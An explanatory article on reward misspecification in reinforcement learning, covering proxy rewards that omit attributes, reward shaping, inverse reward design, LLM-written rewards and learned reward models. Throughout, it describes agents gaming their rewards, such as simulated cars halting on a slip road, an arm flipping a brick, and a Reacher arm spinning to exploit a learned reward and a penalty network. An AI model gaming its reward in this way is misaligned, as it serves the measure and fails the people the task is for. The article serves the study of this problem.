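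The two remedies can also be combined. In each round, the proxy depends only on the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges to the best possible state. If the robot is off at the start, a round that trades quiet for vacuuming ends at 2.4 hours of vacuuming and 9.6 of quiet, with a utility of 7.75. A round that trades quiet for mopping then raises the utility to 8.48, almost the maximum of 8.49. But the proxy has to include quiet in both rounds. The procedure works even if the reward can handle only two attributes at a time, but it fails if an attribute never occurs to anyone.

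### Whether any narrower reward is safe

A designer might hope to find omissions that leave the proxy unhackable, meaning it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues allow ties, so an unhackable proxy may rank two policies equally when the true reward doesn't.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable so long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. They suggest as a rule of thumb that leaving details out is fine if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that stays in.

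Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same problem. Suppose the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives one point for each room. The proxy is still unhackable, because the attic and bedroom together are worth 2.5, more than the kitchen's 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks those two rooms above the kitchen.

All of this applies to deterministic policies, which make the same choice every time. A stochastic policy chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and if the robot can use one, even the two-room proxy fails. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the owner's reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders.

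Skalse and colleagues study Markovian rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A proxy that leaves something out is therefore hackable if it changes the ranking at all, unless either reward is constant in this way.

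The reason is again that a policy's expected return is linear in the reward values. One can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are the expected numbers of times it collects each reward value, and each reward function as a direction in which the return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Small changes to a stochastic policy's action probabilities can move its point in any direction, so there will be a policy at the end of that step.

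Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if bad policies are excluded on the grounds that training only produces good ones. It holds when only policies within a small distance of the best achievable return are considered, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

For a finite set of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. This covers the set of all deterministic policies, but it only means that a safe omission exists. The attic-only proxy fails in that set too. Restricting the policies is most useful when the designer can list them. A robot with eight fixed cleaning programmes has 28 pairs to compare, and someone could ask the owner about each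 pair.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to hacking, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe conditions under which optimisation certainly does damage. Neither result gives the probability that a particular training run will go wrong.

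Designers can also settle for a weaker standard. *Correlated Proxies* requires only that the trained policy do no worse than a base policy. If the base policy is to leave the robot switched off, the robot that vacuumed for four hours and left eight hours quiet met that standard. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same standard and proves, under its own assumptions, that the best policy for its corrected proxy meets it. I expect most practical guarantees to be of this kind, since a guarantee about every pair of policies is almost never available.

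### Nine flawed rewards and agents of increasing size

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often flawed rewards do damage in practice. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks, and scored them on a separate true reward.

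They sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or period.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall as agents grew? | Was the change abrupt? |
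|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
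| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies and for four of the five that measured the wrong quantities or too few. That fits the idea that a missing input is worse than a poor weight, but nine hand-picked cases can't establish it. The results in the table also depend on what one varies. With the Riverraid proxy that underweights movement, longer training eventually reduced the true reward, but larger networks did not.

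The traffic case shows how an abrupt change can happen. Cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the passengers in the stopped cars never got to work. This change would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks' scores.

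In the epidemic, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive care units filled up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, which was all that the proxy measured. A real government might struggle to defend strict rules while hospitals looked empty, but the proxy had no input for that political difficulty. Pan and colleagues also increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent more accurate information about infections. Its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly, so better information for the policy did not make up for the input missing from the reward.

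How to judge the diabetes case depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, but the larger agents' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer that treatment anyway.

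Most of these proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward across runs, even after training, which suggests that they were not simply bad proxies. Only the merging task with speed in place of commuting time had a negative correlation. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

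The agents in these older experiments were small networks that learned narrow control tasks, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed can't be carried over to a modern language model. But the experiments do show that a flawed proxy can look fine with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one.

### Acting safely on variables the reward omits

If a designer can't list everything that matters, the robot might at least be careful with whatever is missing from the list. *Inverse Reward Design* makes this possible by working out how strongly the written reward counts as evidence for each reward the designer might have intended. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes down proxy weights w̃ is

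P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, such as the number of steps taken and vases broken. The number β represents how good we assume the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the training house had no vases. Weights of −10, 0 and 10 on a broken vase would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the proxy provides no evidence about which is right. The robot now meets a vase in a new house, where going round it loses four points. If the robot averages the three weights, it discards its uncertainty, counts the vase as zero and drives through it. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore has the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible weights. At −10, breaking the vase loses ten points and the detour loses only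 four, so the robot goes round.

The experiments used a grid world with dirt, grass and a target. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. The cautious robot drove onto lava substantially less often than one that took the proxy literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal one could be drawn to lava that the classifier had mislabelled as the target. The cautious one found it harder to infer the plausible rewards, because it had to work from behaviour planned on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the raw numbers.

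A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for what counts as a neutral outcome, and the results depend on which one is chosen. One option, described in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), is to compare each state with baseline features. The original method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, that the true reward is among the candidates and that designers make fairly simple mistakes. It also has to solve planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex environments.

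Another limit is that the formula makes the robot cautious only about things that were absent from training, and noise was present throughout. If the robot ran for 12 hours in the training house and the designer kept the reward, that counts as evidence that nobody minds the noise. The robot would therefore avoid lava, which was not in training, but still make enough noise to wake a baby.

Side-effect penalties take another route and discourage the robot from closing off options. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a version that builds on work by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and colleagues. It compares each action with doing nothing:

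Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, ∅) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Each r is a reward the robot might later have to pursue. Q_r(s, a) is the return it could still earn under r after taking action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count. Turner and colleagues subtract λ times the impact from the task reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two such rewards. One gives a point for each of the next ten steps with the vase upright, and the other doesn't depend on the vase. Breaking the vase loses ten points under the first and none under the second, so the average impact is 5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5, which exceeds the four points the robot loses by taking the detour, so it goes round. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is only 2.5, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer no longer needs a vase term in the task reward, but still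 has to choose λ and a set of rewards in which vases matter. If none of those rewards depends on noise, the penalty doesn't protect the baby from it.

The penalty can also stop the robot from starting useful work. Suppose its task is to clear a shelf that holds some old letters. A plan that ends with the letters in the bin has a high impact, so the robot may leave the whole shelf alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead apply the penalty only when the robot chooses its next action. It can then clear most of the shelf, and stop and ask before throwing the letters away. This works only if somebody can answer and the set of possible rewards isn't too broad. If almost every action spoils something according to at least one of those rewards, the robot will do nothing.

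## Writing reward terms by hand from a simulator's full state

A designer who has access to a simulator's full state can add a reward term for any position, speed or contact in one line of code. The hard part is deciding how to convert the variable into a reward value and how much weight to give that term relative to the others.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that a driving reward might have to cover, including progress, collisions, fuel, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. If a designer considers only five weights for each, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and testing each one means training a policy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the objectives conflict and that driving depends on the region, weather and road type, so one set of weights may not suit every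 trip.

Terms that look sensible separately can combine badly. Knox reproduces a highway-driving reward that Min and colleagues published in 2019. The car earns (v − 40)/40 points per step for driving at v km/h, where v is between 40 and 80. It also gains 0.5 for overtaking, loses 0.25 for changing lane and loses 10 for a collision. At 80 km/h it earns one point per step, so ten steps at that speed offset the penalty for a collision. And if overtaking takes one lane change out and another back, the two penalties cancel the bonus.

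Two terms can also measure the same thing. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs. Damage to the car then counts under both terms, while harm to a pedestrian counts only under the first.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward gives points only when the agent completes the task. For example, a robot vacuum might get 1 when it reaches its dock and 0 at every other step. A dense reward gives feedback during the task, for example by adding points as the robot gets closer to the dock.

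Designers choose sparse rewards because they need few inputs and are easy to interpret. If winning a game scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the expected return is the probability of winning, and the agent can't collect reward for anything short of a win. But if the agent never wins by chance, every attempt scores 0, and training has no basis for changing the policy. Designers choose dense rewards mainly to avoid this problem.

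Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) compared the two on a simulated robot arm in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The arm had 7.5 seconds (150 steps) to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another.

| Reward at each step | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 if the bricks are stacked | No progress |
| As above, and 0.25 if the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
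| As above, and 0.125 if the fingers are close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| As above, with smooth terms for the distance to the brick and then to the stacking site | The full task |

The successful reward needed the position of both bricks and the fingers at every step. Popov and colleagues also made the sparse reward work by starting each training attempt partway along a successful run from a controller they had already trained. Every agent then learned the full task within a million steps, whereas learning from scratch with the dense reward took up to ten million. This method requires a demonstrator or a trained controller, but the starting positions aren't part of the reward, so the arm can't earn reward from them.

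### The brick that the arm turned over

Popov and colleagues ran into several failures while designing the dense reward. In the best known, the arm flipped the brick over without stacking it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, which is much easier than placing one brick on another.

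Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. The first condition would have blocked the flip. It needs the brick's orientation, which the simulator already included in the policy's observations, so using it in the reward would have taken almost no extra work. On a real arm, someone would have to measure the orientation, and Popov and colleagues warn that even locating the bricks takes extra equipment. The designer would also have to decide how far the brick may tilt, since a strict rule would withhold the bonus when the arm holds the brick at a slight angle.

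Popov and colleagues blame the flip on a grasping reward calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. A simpler fix may have been to use the height of the brick's centre instead, without including the brick's orientation in the reward. Turning the brick over on the table would then have gained little, because its centre would have ended up at about the same height as before.

In another failure, the arm held on to the brick because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before getting the stacking reward. Suppose 100 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 100 × 0.25 = 25 points, while stacking it straight away earns almost 100. If the arm drops the brick and can't recover it, it gets nothing more. Trying to stack therefore earns more on average only if it works more than about a quarter of the time, and an arm that has just learned to grasp will rarely manage that. The reward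 function had accurate information about both bricks. The failure came from the bonus for the intermediate step, which made the next step too risky.

### Thirty practitioners and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested experienced designers on a task that is simpler than controlling a robot arm and has few inputs. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

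The reward function could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so designing it meant choosing four numbers, one for each combination.

The 30 participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and a postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and discount factor). They were paid $40, and the ten whose agents performed best received another $10.

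A sparse reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have expressed the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added some form of shaping. Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy did as well on the true objective as the sparse reward's policy. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this test when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. Only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 16 (53%) failed to encode the task in that layout.

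One participant set the reward to −1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it is only hungry, −0.35 when it is only thirsty and 1 when it is neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water, so the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it is thirsty again. If it becomes thirsty, it loses a point per step on the way back to the water.

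The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed. According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants reasoned this way at some point, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over a run. A reward that makes sense as a rating of a single moment can be a bad choice when the agent collects it 200 times.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with the algorithm used to develop it but badly with others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice passed in the easier layouts. They trained agents on each participant's rewards using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, one of the participant's earlier rewards beat it by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants, 15 (68%)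 had overfitted.

This is a fairly low bar, since 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is four steps per episode. The test also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and hyperparameters, so it can't distinguish a reward tuned to one algorithm from a poor final choice. Some of the differences were very large, though. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

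The computational experiments give clearer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards, using the same algorithm with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the true objective each time. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, its average score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between about 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. These results all come from one grid world, but they suggest that a hand-tuned reward can stop working when someone changes the training setup.

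### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Trial and error is also common in published research. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They asked some of the research teams how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had tuned the terms or weights until the trained car drove satisfactorily.

At least 13 of the 19 papers included shaping terms, such as bonuses for keeping near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. These terms are hints about how to drive, and they can be wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. One team acknowledged that its car would always try to stay in the centre of a race track, even though that was not the fastest line.

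For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return. This can happen when a reward includes progress. For example, if a car gets one point for each of four steps forward and loses one for crashing, it ends with three points, while the parked car has none.

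The other two rewards put the drives in the right order but still allowed a high risk of crashing. One of them, by Isele and colleagues, gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for time. Apart from the time penalty, ten successful crossings offset one crash. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still rank above not driving at all.

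A designer might defend a small collision penalty by arguing that a large one would teach an untrained car to stay parked. Knox and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Also, one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But a reward tuned by watching one trained car may look fine only because that car rarely crashes, and someone who reuses the reward with a different algorithm can't assume that their car will crash as rarely.

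### Shaping that cancels out

The shaping terms that Fu and colleagues tried to separate from inferred rewards don't change which policy is best. Early experiments with a simulated bicycle showed why such terms are needed. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

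Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed giving every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adding the following term when the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, γ is the discount factor. The potential can be any estimate of how promising a state is, such as minus the distance to the goal. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the added terms sum to

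[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Only the first and last potentials remain, so the route between them doesn't affect the total.

Suppose the robot vacuum has to reach its dock and loses one point per step. Three spots on the floor are 4, 3 and 2 metres from the dock, and the robot can drive between any two of them in one step. A naive bonus gives 3 points for each move that brings the robot closer. The alternative uses a potential of −3 times the distance, which is −12, −9 and −6 at the three spots. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

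| Move | Naive bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 m to 3 m | +3 | −9 − (−12) = +3 |
| From 3 m to 2 m | +3 | −6 − (−9) = +3 |
| From 2 m back to 4 m | 0 | −12 − (−6) = −6 |
| Total for the loop | +6 | 0 |
| Total after losing 3 points for 3 steps | +3 | −3 |

With the naive bonus, the robot can gain three points each time it goes round, for as long as the run lasts. With the potential-based term, it gets the same reward on the first two moves but loses all of it on the third.

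With discounting, the loop still earns the robot no extra shaping reward overall, even though its terms have a positive sum. If γ is 0.9, the three terms in the table become 3.9, 3.6 and −4.8, and their discounted sum is about 3.25. But over an endless run, the last potential is discounted to nothing, so the shaping total is −Φ(s₀), or 12 points, whatever the robot does. The robot collects about 3.25 of these points during the loop and the other 8.75 later.

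The proof for any environment follows the same idea. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. Adding the shaping term changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of shaping term can change the best policy in some environment. To use one safely, a designer has to know something more about the environment.

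The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state and, in the original version, its formula to stay fixed throughout training. Without discounting, the task must also have a final state that every policy eventually reaches, and this state must have a potential of zero. Suppose a designer stops the robot after a fixed time and leaves its last potential in place. A robot that stops 2 metres from the dock then gets −6 − (−12) = 6 points from shaping, while one that stops where it started gets none, so shaping affects their ranking. Setting the final potential to zero gives both robots 12 points, which removes this effect. Knox notes that people often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for each state. A neural network doesn't do that, so even if the best policy is unchanged, training may end up with a different policy.

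The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the best return still available from each state, but a designer who knew this would already have solved the task. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (Dai and Walter, 2019) defines a measure of how hard a problem is to learn and proves that, in a large class of problems, shaping can change it by at most a factor of two. The measure comes from worst-case bounds for certain algorithms, so the result doesn't rule out bigger gains in practice. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly on a simulated humanoid robot, but were much less sensitive to the choice of weights than ordinary shaping terms.

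A designer can even leave the hints out of the reward and put them in the initial guesses of Q, which many algorithms start with and correct during training. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial guesses include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping term. Either way, the designer can use any variable in the simulator's state to guide learning with little risk of changing the task. If the height of the brick's underside had entered only through a potential, the arm might still have flipped the brick while it was learning, but it could not have gained from the flip in the long run.

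### Reward functions that receive only the goal

Some software, by design, does not pass most of the simulator's state to the reward function. In Gymnasium-Robotics, a library of simulated robot tasks that grew out of OpenAI's Gym, the reward function for many tasks takes three inputs: the achieved goal, the desired goal and a field called "info" for anything extra. In a task where an arm pushes a block, the achieved goal is the block's current position and the desired goal is its target position. The sparse version of the reward is 0 if the two are within 5 cm of each other and −1 otherwise. The policy can use the arm's joint angles and speeds, but the reward function does not receive them.

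This arrangement suits hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. Suppose the arm tries to push a block 30 cm, but the block stops after 20 cm. Every step scores −1, so the arm learns little from the attempt. The algorithm therefore stores a second copy of the attempt with the goal changed to 20 cm and recalculates the rewards. The last step now scores 0, so the arm has an example of a successful push to learn from.

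To do this, the algorithm must be able to run the reward function on old data with a goal that wasn't set at the time. The two goals are enough for that. A reward function that looked up the block's position in the running simulator would get the current position, from a different attempt. Saving the full state at every step would solve this but take more storage. Similarly, if the "info" field contains a flag for whether the arm reached the original goal, and the reward function uses that flag, the recalculated reward will be wrong.

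The narrow interface rules out a brick-flipping bonus based on details of the arm or block that aren't in the goal, but it also rules out useful terms. If the arm knocks over a glass while pushing the block, the copied attempt still counts as a complete success unless the designer adds the glass to the goal or to "info". The same limit applies to penalizing effort, because the action isn't one of the three inputs.

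### Rewards that language models write

Language models can now write reward code too. Eureka, an influential early system that Ma and colleagues published in 2023, gave GPT-4 a short description of the task and the simulated environment's source code, with the reward removed, so that GPT-4 could see which variables it could use. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each and scored the policies with a separate, human-written measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate, with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and asked for improved versions. The process ran for five rounds.

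Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of them, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. However, Eureka chose its rewards using the same measure of success as this comparison, and the human experts may not have been aiming for that measure.

Eureka's feedback is designed to catch obvious faults in the candidates, such as code that doesn't run or one term so large that the others hardly matter. It is less likely to catch something that the measure of success leaves out, such as noise. Access to the full source code doesn't help, because a variable for the robot's noise level doesn't indicate that a baby is asleep.

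Eureka also automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied, running many more trials than a person could in an hour. Its search picks whichever reward does best with one training setup, so the reward may overfit to that setup. Booth and colleagues note that automated reinforcement learning methods usually settle the reward before tuning the other choices, and their results suggest that tuning everything together may be better.

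*REvolve* (Hazra et al., 2025) uses human judgement as its measure of success. It also has a language model write and revise reward code, but people watch recordings of the trained policies and judge which behave better, and those judgements decide which rewards are kept. The tasks included driving, where good behaviour is hard to capture in a formula. People can notice a jerky ride or a near miss that nobody thought to include in the measure. They can only judge what the recordings show, though, so a policy that burns too much fuel may still look fine.

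## Choosing the inputs of a reward model learned from data

*REvolve* uses people's judgements to choose between pieces of reward code. A reward model instead learns from such judgements to produce the score directly. The designer no longer sets any weights but still chooses the network's inputs, and training determines how much each input affects the score. An unneeded input can therefore gain weight without anyone noticing, whereas an unneeded variable in hand-written code does nothing until someone writes a term for it.

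### How comparisons become a reward

The usual data are comparisons, in which a person watches two recorded runs and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, gives the probability of each answer. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of runs A and B, the probability that the person prefers B is

P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

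Only the difference between the totals matters. If run B leads by 2 points, the probability is about 88%, whether the totals are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

Suppose a householder compares runs of the robot vacuum cleaner, and the reward model has two inputs. The input x is 1 if the floor ends up clean, and z is 1 if the run took place in the morning. The total reward is w₁x + w₂z. Each comparison changes each weight in proportion to

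(1 − p) × (input in the preferred run − input in the rejected run)

where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the householder's answer. The householder's reason for the answer appears nowhere in this expression. If every clean run happened in the morning and every dirty one in the evening, both inputs differ by 1 whenever a clean run beats a dirty one. Both weights then grow at the same rate.

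Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give a clean morning run an 88% chance of beating a dirty evening run, so the comparisons fit all three pairs equally well. Many engineers add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Here it favours the wrong weights of 1 and 1, because 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² + 0² = 4. New comparisons from the same house don't expose the error, because they contain the same coincidence. The error shows only when a robot trained on the reward starts choosing its own hours. With weights of 1 and 1, a morning spent in the dock scores as much as a clean floor in the evening.

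### Accurate reward models and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment on this problem, which used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

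Tien and colleagues used tasks with a known true reward and decided every comparison by it, so the main results involve no human error. To get runs of varying quality, they took a trained expert and replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of the resulting 324 runs, giving 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these, trained a policy on it for a million steps, and scored the policy on the true task. They measured the reward model's test accuracy on 1,770 further comparisons between 60 separate runs.

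| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward model ranked the worse policy higher. In Reacher, the failed policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. So the main reason for the poor policies was not that reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour with the highest learned reward.

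The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin. The true reward depends on the distance between the tip and the target and on the torque at the joints, which account for 5 of the reward model's 13 inputs. The other eight are distractor features: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speeds of the two joints. In the training runs, faster joints were associated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed.

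A small weight can do a lot of harm if the policy can make the input large enough. Suppose the weight is 0.01 and the joints never exceed a speed of 10 in the training runs. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the reward at any step and hardly affects the test accuracy. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 500 gets 5 points per step from speed. No comparison contradicts this score, because the arm never spins that fast in the recorded runs.

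When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, the arm's performance improved drastically. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. Adding data helped much less than removing distractors. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised Reacher's success rate only from 4% to 10%, but the average score on the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The data were also less varied than one might assume from the larger figure, since each of the 324 runs appears in 323 comparisons.

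Removing the distractors also slightly raised test accuracy, so the comparisons did contain some evidence against them. But accuracy poorly predicted which reward models would train good policies. When the simulated person sometimes answered wrongly, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others that had seen less data and reached 98.5%. One kind of simulated person answered under 3% of comparisons wrongly, and even this did clear damage. Errors and distractors together caused a large loss in performance.

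Tien and colleagues also tried two common remedies. The first was to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy strayed from the kind of states and actions in the training runs. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, estimated how far the policy had strayed. The penalty made things worse, because the policy learned to exploit the second network as well. They then collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with the old runs. The policies still did badly, which is surprising, since the new runs should include the spinning arm and comparisons that count against it. Tien and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, so more comparisons, or better-timed ones, might help more.

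Tien and colleagues got better results on the simplest task they tried, the running robot Half-Cheetah. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned and true rewards were high for roughly the same policies. The trained policies still fell short, which Tien and colleagues attributed in this case to the reinforcement learning.

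### Hiding the food

The Reacher results favour short lists of inputs, but the Feeding task shows that a list can be too short. The true reward depends on whether the food goes into the person's mouth, onto the person or onto the floor. Tien and colleagues hid the food from both the reward model and the policy, and compared the results with two other arrangements.

| Reward used in training | Was the food hidden? | Success |
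|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | No | 97.3% |
| Learned from comparisons | Yes | 4.0% |
| True reward | From the policy only | 99.0% |

The arm in the middle row brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. Its reward model could score the distance from the spoon to the mouth but had no input that distinguished a full spoon from an empty one. The 97.3% success rate in the top row is far above the 60.3% in the main results for the same task, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the details of the training run. The drop to 4% is too large to explain that way.

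In the last row, the policy trained on the true reward fed the person almost every time, even though it never observed the food either. It could learn to carry the spoon steadily because spilling lowered its reward during training. The reward model needed privileged information that the policy could do without. Giving both networks the same observations is often the simplest way to write the code, but it may leave out something that only the reward model needs.

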